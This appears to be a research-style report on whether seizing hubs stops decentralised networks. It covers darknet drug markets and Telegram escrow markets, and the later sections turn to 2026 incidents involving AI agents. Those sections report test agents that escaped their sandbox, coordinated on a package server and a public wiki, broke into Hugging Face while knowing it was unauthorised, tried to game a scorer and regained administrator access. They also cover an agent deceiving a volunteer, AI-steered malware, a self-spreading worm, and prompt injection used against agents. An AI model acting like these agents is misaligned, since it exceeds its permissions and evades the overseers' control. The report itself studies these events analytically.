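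The markets that police closed in 2026 were much smaller. London officers infiltrated AEGIS, which had 30 active sellers, and used its server data to identify administrators, sellers and customers, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes website making millions in drug sales*. In May, German authorities closed Crimenetwork for the second time. The relaunched market had attracted about 22,000 users and more than 100 sellers, according to *Crimenetwork's Second Takedown* (Miller, 2026).

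Operators who close their own markets may still be arrested years later. Dream Market shut in 2019, but German police arrested its suspected main administrator in May 2026. American prosecutors accused him of laundering commissions from the market's administrator accounts, partly by buying gold bars (IRS, *German citizen charged with laundering funds linked to prominent darknet marketplace*, 2026). Empire Market's operators disappeared with their users' money in 2020, and one of the market's creators has since received a 40-year sentence (Paganini, *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace*, 2026). Bitcoin records are permanent, so investigators can re-examine old payments when they have better tools or a new list of names.

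### Why OpenBazaar stayed small

Programmers began developing OpenBazaar in 2014 as a market with no operator to arrest. Sellers hosted their own shops, and buyers connected to them through a peer-to-peer network. OpenBazaar's first full version came out in 2016.

OpenBazaar also had no central pool of escrowed money. A buyer could pay into a bitcoin address with three keys, held by the buyer, the seller and a moderator they had agreed on. Releasing the money took any two keys, so no one person could take it. If the sale went well, the buyer and seller released the money themselves. If they disagreed, the moderator sided with one of them.

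In *Open Market or Ghost Town?* (2020), Arps and Christin monitored OpenBazaar for 14 months. They saw 6,651 participants, more than half of them for a day or less. On an average day, only about 80 were active at the same time. Most listed items appeared to be legal, but illegal products accounted for most of the sales they could measure.

Several of its problems came from the work that a market's operator would normally do:

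- **Search.** The network had no complete central catalog. OB1, the company that led development, ran a search engine that left out illegal goods, and anyone who wanted those had to find another way to locate a shop.
- **Disputes.** Buyers had to decide which moderators to trust. A dishonest seller could try to steer them toward a friend, and no market staff stood behind the moderator's decision.
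- **Privacy.** Early versions exposed members' internet addresses to one another. OpenBazaar later supported Tor, but only 980 of the participants that Arps and Christin saw ever used it.
- **Availability.** At first a shop disappeared when its owner's computer went offline. The 2017 version let other members store copies of its pages, which reduced the problem.

Arps and Christin couldn't tell which problem mattered most, and people may not have wanted a decentralized market. Customers may also need to do extra setup to use one, even when the software has no serious faults. In *Blockchain-based Ecommerce It's an Evolution NOT a Revolution* (2025), an experiment with a different decentralized market, participants had to connect to the Ethereum blockchain before they could trade. Someone buying drugs on an ordinary darknet market also needs cryptocurrency, but the operator provides the catalog,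 ratings and help with disputes in one place.

OB1, the company that supported OpenBazaar, closed its services in early 2021 after running short of money. The software remained available because OpenBazaar had no operator that could shut it down completely, but users lost the company's search engine and other support that had made it convenient.

People do trade directly without OpenBazaar. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) traced about $1.58 billion in bitcoin payments between AlphaBay users outside the market, nearly three times the $537 million that users sent to AlphaBay itself. Bitcoin records don't show what those payments were for, so some may have had nothing to do with illegal goods. But a buyer who has found a reliable seller has less need for a market's search engine or escrow, and can pay the seller directly.

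### Telegram as a new hub

Many sellers found customers through Telegram, a messaging app that already had hundreds of millions of users. A seller can open a channel in minutes, without running a server or learning to use Tor. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that after takedowns of large markets, people buying fraud tools and stolen data moved to smaller shops and Telegram channels. This spreads the trade among many channels, but Telegram can close all the channels on its app. Since September 2024, Telegram has also said it will give authorities criminal suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests.

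The largest Telegram markets also had operators. Haowang Guarantee, formerly Huione Guarantee, ran groups where Chinese-speaking criminals bought money-laundering services, stolen data and equipment for online scams. Sellers paid it a deposit, and it held buyers' money in escrow, as Silk Road had. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that Haowang had handled $27 billion, far more than any market on Tor.

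In May 2025, after Elliptic and a Wired reporter drew attention to the trade, Telegram banned thousands of accounts linked to Haowang and a rival, Xinbi Guarantee. Haowang announced it was closing. The bans did not require finding a hidden server or arresting anyone.

But within about a month, Xinbi had rebuilt its channels, and many of Haowang's customers had moved to Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram market partly owned by Haowang's parent company. Telegram declined to ban all such markets, saying it would judge them case by case because some Chinese users relied on them to get around their government's limits on moving money abroad.

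## Did seizing darknet markets reduce the trade?

Like Haowang's customers, users of drug markets on Tor have usually moved to another market after a closure. Total sales dipped and then recovered, sometimes within days. Sales might have grown faster without the seizure, though, so a recovery doesn't show that it had no effect.

Researchers can't watch the sales directly, so they count either reviews or bitcoin payments. Many markets require buyers to leave a review after each order, which anyone with an account can read. The reviews show who sold what, but only on markets that require them. Researchers can also count bitcoin payments on markets where reviews are optional, but the payments don't show what the buyer received.

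### Sales after Silk Road

For *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015), Soska and Christin copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times and estimated sales for 16 of them. They counted each review as the sale of one unit at the nearest listed price they had recorded. This gives a low estimate, since some buyers order several units at once. They also discarded implausibly high prices, because sellers who run out of stock sometimes raise the price to discourage orders without losing the listing's reviews.

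Markets on Tor are often offline, so a single copy of one misses many pages. Soska and Christin estimated the gaps with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one copy contains 600 reviews, and a later copy contains 500 from the same period, 300 of which were also in the first. This suggests that the first copy caught about 60 percent of the reviews, so the market had about 1,000. By this method, one copy of Agora caught less than half its reviews on average, but ten or more copies together typically caught about 90 percent.

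Silk Road was taking in about $300,000 a day in early 2013. Soska and Christin weren't collecting data when the FBI closed it that October, so they couldn't measure the initial fall. When they resumed shortly afterward, a rival, Black Market Reloaded, had already picked up much of the lost trade. By late January 2014, total sales were far above their level before the seizure, even though two of the main replacements had also closed.

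The seizure of Silk Road changed what people bought for a while. Cannabis rose to as much as half of all sales after the site closed, and again after later closures and a large theft from Silk Road 2.0. Each time, the mix of drugs took two or three months to return to normal. Soska and Christin suggest that people were avoiding drugs that carry heavier sentences.

### Two months of lower sales after Onymous

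Operation Onymous closed several markets at once in November 2014. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets for 41 weeks before the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police seized three of them (Silk Road 2.0, Cloud 9 and Hydra, which predates the Russian market of the same name). Agora and Evolution stayed open.

The number of reviews fell for about nine weeks, including at the two markets that police hadn't seized. Fewer new sellers joined those markets, and buyers concentrated their orders on fewer sellers. Sales rebounded from January 2015 and eventually rose well above their level before the operation. The number of active sellers had almost returned to its October high by March. Prices never rose, which suggests that buyers didn't face a shortage.

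Most of the sellers who had worked only on the seized markets did not reappear under a recognizable name.

| Where sellers had been active before Onymous | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on seized markets | 6% | 8% |
| Only on surviving markets | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The 8 percent is a minimum, because Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched sellers by name, allowing for small differences in spelling, and would have missed anyone who chose a new name. Some sellers may also have moved to smaller markets or started selling offline. The seizures did more harm to people who relied on a single market, and sellers could protect themselves by opening accounts on several.

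These results come from pages that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected irregularly, four times in some weeks and not at all in others. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni therefore relied on broad trends and did not test whether the changes were statistically significant.

Soska and Christin found a weaker recovery. Sales in their data returned to more than half their previous level within weeks, but they discarded their figures from February 2015 onward as too incomplete. They measured sales in dollars, while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted reviews, so the rebound may have been smaller in money than in orders. The difference may also reflect the studies' different end dates.

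*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* compared the number of sellers on 39 markets after each event with the number predicted by the earlier trend. It found 627 fewer sellers after Onymous and 910 fewer after Evolution closed in March 2015. Evolution closed because its operators disappeared with their users' money (an exit scam), not because of police action. By then it accounted for about 72 percent of the reviews that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted, so the recovery after Onymous had left most buyers exposed to theft by one market's operators.

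### Where users go after a closure

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* examined 24 closures between 2011 and 2019 using 133 million bitcoin transactions. Twelve were exit scams, nine were police raids and three were voluntary. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had grouped bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same user and identified those that belonged to markets.

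After a closure, total trading volume recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users active on other markets was 85 percent of what the researchers would have expected had the market stayed open. The median user who moved to another market had exchanged about $3,900 in bitcoin overall, ten times as much as the median user who did not. Many of a market's customers can therefore leave for good without much effect on total trade.

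Nine days is much shorter than the nine weeks that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found after Onymous, but the studies measured different things. The nine-day average covers closures of single markets, including some too small to change the total much. Bitcoin payments show up as soon as a buyer places an order, while reviews appear after delivery. Tracing payments can also identify a seller who has changed names, if the seller keeps the same bitcoin wallet.

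About 66 percent of the users who moved to another market in the first week went to the same one, usually the market with the most trade. That market's share of all trade roughly doubled to 27 percent within about six days.

Sellers of stolen data also move between markets. In *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues (2022) tracked 979 seller names on 17 markets from November 2020 to February 2021, during which police seized a large one, DarkMarket. They linked two markets if sellers from one had started selling on the other. Nearly all the markets were connected, directly or through others.

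Ouellet and colleagues then tested what predicted where sellers moved next. Sellers tended to go where earlier sellers from the same market had gone. The researchers had expected the seizure to strengthen this tendency, but it stayed about the same. They could not fully copy DarkMarket in its last three weeks, so their data are incomplete for a crucial period. If the pattern holds elsewhere, police could predict where a market's sellers will go and prepare for them, as they did by taking over Hansa before closing AlphaBay.

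The administrators of the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed it in October 2021, citing security. A successor, Flugsvamp 4.0, opened three days later, but rumors of fraud surrounded it, and most sellers moved to the German-run market Archetyp instead. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, studied 83 of these sellers and found that those with higher daily sales tended to move earlier, a moderately strong correlation. Forum posts from the time suggested that others followed the best-known sellers.

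But Waldner and Moeller measured those sales on Archetyp itself. Sellers who arrived first could reach the Swedish buyers before other sellers did, so high sales may have been a result of early arrival as well as a cause of it.

*Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, which covers 40 markets, found that pairs of users who regularly paid each other directly, without going through a market, tended to keep doing so after the market where they both traded closed. Counting only sales on the surviving markets would miss these payments and make a closure look more effective than it was.

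### Did running Hansa do more damage?

Dutch police ran Hansa for about a month in 2017, partly because earlier seizures had only driven users to other markets. One officer told WIRED that they hoped to "really damage the trust in this whole system." If they succeeded, Hansa's users should have behaved differently from AlphaBay's, who had lost their market in a more ordinary seizure.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for a difference among the 220 sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They looked up each seller in Grams, a darknet market search engine that could find sellers by name or PGP key. Sellers publish these encryption keys so that customers can write to them privately, and customers can also use the keys to recognize a seller who has changed names.

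Half of the new sellers came from AlphaBay, 8 percent had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2 percent had sold on Hansa alone. (One sentence in the paper gives AlphaBay's share as 40 percent, but only the higher figure fits its count of 131 sellers with a known past.) The remaining 40 percent of new sellers had no traceable past, but Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of them were Hansa or AlphaBay sellers who had abandoned their old identities. A few sellers had tried to do this and failed, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

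Hansa's smaller size partly explains the near absence of its sellers among the newcomers to Dream Market. AlphaBay had 40,000 sellers, compared with 3,600 on Hansa at its height, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Among the newcomers who had used only one of the two markets, AlphaBay sellers outnumbered Hansa sellers by more than 20 to 1, which suggests that Hansa's sellers stayed away or hid. But if sellers who had used both markets count toward each, the ratio falls to about 6 to 1, and Hansa's sellers were more common than the market's size would predict.

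The large share of sellers with no known past is better evidence of a change, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many such sellers joined Dream Market in an ordinary summer. Of the 131 sellers with a known past, two-thirds had kept both their name and their key, so most of the sellers who could be traced were apparently not frightened enough to give up a good record.

### Chua's measure of distrust

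Chua (2021) measured whether buyers had lost trust, which seller counts don't show. It used the returns to reputation, which are the extra earnings a seller gets from a better record.

Suppose two sellers offer the same drug in the same quantity. One has hundreds of good reviews and charges $110, while the other is new and can charge only $100. Buyers are paying the extra $10 to avoid the risk of dealing with a new seller. The gap might grow to $20 if they become more suspicious of new sellers, and it should shrink if they stop worrying.

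Sellers on a real market differ in many ways besides their ratings, so a researcher has to compare similar products and estimate how much prices or sales rise with a seller's rating, before and after an event. A stronger relationship after the event suggests more distrust. Any closure sends displaced sellers and nervous buyers to other markets, so the researcher also needs to compare the event with an ordinary closure.

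Chua found that returns to reputation rose after police impersonated a market's staff, but not after an ordinary closure. The Dutch police had hoped for this effect. Losing a market doesn't by itself explain the increase, because users lost one in both cases.

However, the measure captures only distrust of individual sellers. Good reviews may reassure a buyer that a seller will send the drugs and is not an undercover officer, but they offer no protection if police are secretly running the whole market, as they had with Hansa. Buyers who feared this most might have stopped using the markets altogether, in which case their distrust would no longer affect prices.

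Returns to a long sales record could also rise for reasons other than distrust. If many experienced sellers start again under new names, as van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect, long records become scarcer and the sellers who still have one can charge more. Police involvement would still be the cause, but buyers might be no more suspicious than before. The comparison also rests on very few events, and the closure of a police-run market could differ from an ordinary closure in market size, timing or press coverage.

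*Dealing with Uncertainty* studied sellers whose ratings were reset to zero when they moved to another market after one of the two largest disappeared. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average, and a 1 percent increase in rating raised prices by about 1 percent. Ratings and prices recovered after roughly three months, so a reliable seller can rebuild a lost reputation.

Markets have also made it easier for sellers to move between them. Ouellet and colleagues describe research by the sociologist Ladegaard, who found that after a major police operation many markets began verifying the identities sellers had used elsewhere. Sellers could then bring their reputations to a new market, so the operation had led markets to build a better defense against the next one.

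### What users said about it

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) compared the 2017 action against AlphaBay and Hansa with Operation Hyperion, in which police warned suspected buyers and sellers by letter, by phone or in person in late 2016. Swedish police said they had spoken to 3,000 suspects, while New Zealand police had approached 160 and the FBI 150.

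Bradley and Stringhini collected discussions from two Reddit forums about darknet markets. Comments rose from about 17,800 to 27,800 in the week when news broke that police had closed AlphaBay; the weekly average over the whole period was 8,400. Activity fell slightly during the week of Hyperion, and they found only 78 relevant posts even after widening the search. They concluded from the amount and content of the discussion that the action against the two markets had the greater effect.

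But AlphaBay was the largest market, and its closure affected everyone who had money there, so users would have discussed it whatever method police used. A person who gets a warning letter also has good reason not to mention it on Reddit. Nobody can verify what the posters claimed, or tell how many of them bought or sold drugs. The discussions are better evidence that users noticed the Hansa operation than that it changed their behavior.

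### Moved or held back?

Some researchers argue that closures only move the trade. Horton-Eddison, Shortis and colleagues (2021) argue that takedowns don't reduce its size and encourage people to open more markets and improve their security. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025) reviewed major enforcement actions against drug markets of all kinds and found that none had a demonstrable lasting effect. Publicity may even help the trade. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite Ladegaard's work linking higher sales after the two Silk Road seizures to news coverage. Articles about kino.to similarly sent new visitors to pirate sites.

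The other view is that repeated closures keep the trade smaller than it would otherwise be. Sales would recover after each closure under either view, so the recoveries aren't evidence for one over the other.

Repeated closures can hold back sales even if a researcher studying any one of them would correctly find that sales soon recovered. Suppose sales grow by 4 percent a month without interruption, which makes them 4.1 times as large after three years. If police close a market twice a year, and sales take two months to recover each time, the six closures take up 12 months and leave 24 for growth. Sales end up 2.6 times as large, or about 38 percent lower than without the closures.

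The best evidence that shutting down darknet markets restrains the drug trade comes from the Russian-language market Hydra. *Hydra*, a study of the market's sales, found that it lasted substantially longer than any other known darknet market and sold drugs both wholesale and to individual users. The study concludes that policies of shutting markets down have a large effect on the drug trade as a whole, and that much of the trade could move online without them.

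Darknet market revenue also fell unusually sharply after the seizure of Hydra. Chainalysis estimated that these markets took in $3.1 billion worldwide in 2021 and $1.5 billion in 2022, the year of the seizure. The trade evidently doesn't always recover within nine days, and a market that dominates its region may be much harder to replace than one with several close rivals.

But Hydra also differed from Western markets in relying less on the mail and in selling money-laundering services, which inflated its revenue. One case from one region can't show how large AlphaBay would have become if police had left it alone.

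There is strong evidence that a typical seizure has only a brief effect. The evidence that many seizures together have held the trade back is weaker, but the studies of individual closures don't contradict it, and the Hydra case suggests that the effect could be large.

### Revenue since 2024

Estimates of the trade's current size are rough. Chainalysis put bitcoin payments to darknet markets at just over $2 billion in 2024, more than in 2022 but well below the 2021 figure. Such totals leave out addresses that nobody has yet linked to a market, so companies often revise them upward. They also include payments for things other than drugs.

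The bigger gap in counts of bitcoin payments is that they miss sales made in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, receiver and amount of each payment. The darknet market Archetyp required Monero, according to the researchers Morgenthaler and Childs. It had more than 17,000 listings when police seized it in June 2025, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Morgenthaler and Childs expect its closure to have only a short-term effect.

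Police eventually got Archetyp's records. Eurojust put its total sales at €250 million or more, and German prosecutors put them at €330 million. Both figures cover a little over five years, so average sales were roughly €50 million to €65 million a year, though sales in the final year could have been much higher. These are still the firmest figures for any large Western market operating in 2025, but Archetyp no longer exists.

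The spread of Monero also makes older trends harder to interpret. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* found that total volume began falling at the end of 2018, after years of growth. The decline could be a delayed effect of lost trust, but bitcoin records would also show a decline if sellers had started asking for Monero or dealing directly with regular customers.

### Data that could separate the two views

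A better test would compare places that a closure affected to different degrees, as researchers did with Megaupload and film sales. Flugsvamp served Sweden and Hydra served Russian speakers, so researchers could compare online drug buying in Sweden and Russian-speaking countries with buying in countries whose main markets stayed open. They would need several such closures, and sales records from well before each, to estimate how fast the trade would have grown without them.

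Researchers would also need to follow sellers who change names. Police now have passwords, messages and payment details from the seized servers of Hansa, Archetyp and other markets, and these could link a seller's old and new accounts. If most of the sellers who vanished after Onymous or Hansa turned up elsewhere, the closures mainly moved them, but if they stayed away and new sellers did not fully replace them, the closures reduced the trade.

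Surveys could show whether buyers who quit a market buy from a dealer in person instead. Measuring total drug use, for example by testing a city's wastewater, would be less helpful. Silk Road's sales of about $80 million a year were much less than 1 percent of the world's illegal drug trade, according to Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, so even if a seizure had permanently ended those sales, the drop in drug use would have been too small for such a test to detect.

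## What have AI agents done so far without a central controller?

Silk Road and Sality each had someone who gave the orders. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents began working together without being told to, using servers and websites that people had built for other purposes. They had no operator in the usual sense, but they still needed computers to run their AI model and a place to leave messages. Whether removing either one could have stopped them depends on the case.

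### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

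Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read unaided, so they relied on AI models that often made mistakes. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the record of events before and after comes mostly from OpenAI.

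The agents communicated through a package server, an internal machine they could install software from. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note there on May 12 asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The server could also reach the internet, and agents found ways to send requests through it. OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving messages came from other training in which it had let agents collaborate.

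Many of the agents on the board had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the hacking, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

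### Coordinators that came and went

Nobody had put any agent in charge, but a few began assigning work to others. The busiest of these sent roughly 20 percent of all assignments on July 9. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. By July 11 its share had dropped to about 5 percent, and a different agent had become an important coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The group could probably have survived the loss of any one coordinator.

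Losing all of the central coordinators may have mattered more. By the morning of July 12, every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified had ended its run, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But the drop could also have happened because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, or because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

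### What stopped the agents

OpenAI took down the message board twice, and only the second takedown lasted. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the test but let it continue | Agents kept using the board |
| July 5 | OpenAI took the package server offline and then rebuilt it | The old messages disappeared |
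| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | Agents had a new board by July 8 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | The attack on Hugging Face ended |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the test and disabled 311 storage areas that held messages | Agents lost the board |
| July 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down the main model and its close relatives | It found one more version running on July 29 |

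The July 5 takedown failed because it removed the messages but left the agents a server where they could write new ones. OpenAI had rebuilt the server for security reasons, not to shut down the message board, and says the leaders of the response didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

Keeping the server offline would probably have stopped most of the coordination, since it carried both the main board and much of the agents' internet traffic. The agents also used some smaller boards, so a few might have stayed in touch. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from this part of its research systems, but by then it had also stopped the test, so the effect of removing the server alone is unknown.

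Stopping the agents' runs would have worked in any case, because the model that chose their actions ran on OpenAI's computers, even though the agents executed code on other companies' machines. OpenAI was therefore a hub, although it wasn't giving the orders.

Even so, shutting down one group of agents doesn't remove what it left behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had stored on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

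### A German wiki with one moderator

Other OpenAI agents had already begun posting in May on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. They were doing web research, apparently against a time limit, and left one another answers. The researchers who found the posts said the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

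The researchers counted 18,000 posts. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to the Ars Technica report *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, though the number of agents may differ. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that about half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI and that server logs pointed to cloud computers OpenAI sometimes uses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the activity.

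A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting pages by hand. Business Today (2026) reported that this took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks. Hesse (2026) reported in *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* that the moderator removed about 100 pages a day, while the agents at times created about 400. On June 19, agents noted that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names near the end of the alphabet.

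The posts stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) could only presume that OpenAI had shut the agents down, which would again make OpenAI the hub.

Closing DseWiki would probably have interrupted the agents without stopping them. They had made test edits on another wiki two weeks before they started posting links there. Axios reported likely agent posts on at least 14 sites (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026), but much of this was unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests (Januschewsky, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, 2026).

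Agents that lose one meeting place have to find the same new one, much as a new Gnutella user needs the address of at least one member. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents found DseWiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model to look there. If so, the agents might have struggled to regroup somewhere unfamiliar, at least until further training taught the model a new location. If they instead found it by searching for any suitable wiki, they could have searched again.

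The moderator could delete pages but could not stop the agents. Only OpenAI was in a position to do that. It did not announce the incident, although Seetharaman and Satter report that it had known for weeks before outside researchers published their findings on September 4. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the wiki activity similar to cases of misalignment, or unintended model behavior, that it had already disclosed, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

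### Objections to the word "rogue"

News reports usually called these agents "rogue." In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody objects that the word describes software as if it were human, makes good headlines and obscures more important issues.

One of those issues is that OpenAI ran the July agents without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later repeated the hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. For the July tests, OpenAI also had not switched on its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company could have ended the agents' runs at any time, so "rogue" is also misleading in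 suggesting that they had escaped its control.

The word is still partly accurate. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then did it anyway, while others read the same board and declined to join. A description that mentions only faulty test settings omits those differences.

Moody also describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The agent needed no other agents to do this, but it depended on the institute's test to keep running. The institute noticed it when the agent's use of Tor set off an alert.

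### Moltbook: many agents, one website

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, was designed for agents to talk to one another. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes it as a Reddit-style site started by Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI. Only agents were supposed to post, but people could read the posts. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents.

About 17,000 people were behind the site's agents, with nearly ninety agents each on average, so the population was smaller and less scattered than it looked. Every post also went through that one website, and closing it would have ended the conversation immediately, just as switching off Napster's servers ended its searches.

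Shutting down Moltbook would not have stopped the agents. Most used OpenClaw, free software that gives an agent access to its owner's computer, and they could have continued working for their owners. OpenClaw works with any AI model, but in Moltbook's first days the most popular choice was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic could therefore have disabled many of the agents by refusing their requests, until their owners switched to another model. We don't know how many would have switched.

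### Malware that consults AI models

Criminals can also use AI models to make some of a botnet operator's decisions. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes ClosedQuorum, Windows malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which was found by Talos, Cisco's security research group. The malware queries up to four commercial AI models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) about what to do next, instead of waiting for orders from a command server. Each model votes for an action, and the malware carries out the one with the most votes.

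ClosedQuorum has no confirmed victims. The public version contains dummy account keys, so Talos could read the code for the whole process but never saw it run from start to finish. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums.

A working copy of the malware would depend on its accounts with the AI companies. If one company closed an account, the remaining models could presumably still vote, so every company in use would have to act. They could all do so, whereas nobody could delete Glassworm's notes from the blockchain. If every company refused its requests, the malware would stay on the computer with nothing to choose its next step.

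*New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes x47.c, a botnet that uses AI for a narrower job. It uses Grok, xAI's model, to choose from a list of preset actions that help the malware stay on a computer. The botnet can also flood websites with traffic, steal passwords and route other people's traffic through infected computers.

If xAI blocked those requests, x47.c would lose that help, but its other functions might still work. It isn't clear what else the botnet depends on, so Grok may not be its hub.

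### A worm that brings its own model

Malware can avoid depending on an AI company by using a model with open weights. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so software updates that fix the flaws they exploit stop them. The worm in the experiment used an open-weights model to work out a different attack for each machine.

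The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave each one common security weaknesses. They released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days without human help.

| Result per run | Average |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 of 33 |
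| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 |

The paper describes the second result as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended.

The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) and was unreliable by itself. Models of this size repeat attacks that have already failed, lose track of which machine they are connected to and write faulty code. The researchers compensated with software that divided the work into stages, stored discoveries and supplied technical information when the model needed it.

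Having many copies also makes up for failures by individual agents. Suppose each agent has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a machine. If ten agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The real benefit would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Every machine in the test had a weakness for the worm to find, which favored the worm, but the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide. The success rates therefore can't predict how far it would spread through a real company's network.

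No company could have stopped this worm by closing an account. Guan and colleagues say it also had no single point of control whose removal would halt its spread. When the worm reached a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed another copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines relied on these GPU machines to answer their queries, somewhat as Sality's computers relied on super-peers. If defenders had disconnected every machine running the model, the remaining copies would have had no model to plan their attacks. But if they had missed one, it could have kept breaking into machines and installed the model on the next one with a suitable GPU.

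## Would sinkholing, domain seizure and arrests stop AI agents with no hub?

No company could have switched off that worm, but defenders have stopped other networks without a hub by isolating their members, taking over domain names, arresting operators and deleting malware. Each method depended on a particular weakness in the network, and AI agents have only some of those weaknesses. They also need an AI model and computers that can run it, which is a weakness botnets lacked.

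No publicly known takedown has targeted agents that ran their own model, so the evidence comes from older takedowns, laboratory tests, and incidents in which a company could still stop the agents.

### Sinkholing needs members that accept strangers

Sinkholing worked against Sality because infected computers accepted any new computer that answered correctly and the operator couldn't change what counted as a correct answer.

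The agents that have coordinated so far were at least as open. Anyone could edit DseWiki, the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left each other answers, so a defender could have posted false notes there under an invented name. A false note might do more than a false peer list, because a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from information. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how criminals can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding a command in an email or web page that an office assistant will read. Defenders could use the same trick to direct hostile agents to a sinkhole or tell them to stop.

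The results would be less predictable than those of emptying a peer list. Computers running the same version of Sality followed the same fixed rules, but some of the agents that read OpenAI's internal message board joined the attack on Hugging Face and others declined.

Agents can also change how they communicate, as some did when DseWiki's moderator began deleting their pages. ZeroAccess could adapt only when its operator wrote an update. But agents that move to a new channel have to tell each other where it is, and a defender who has already joined would get the same message.

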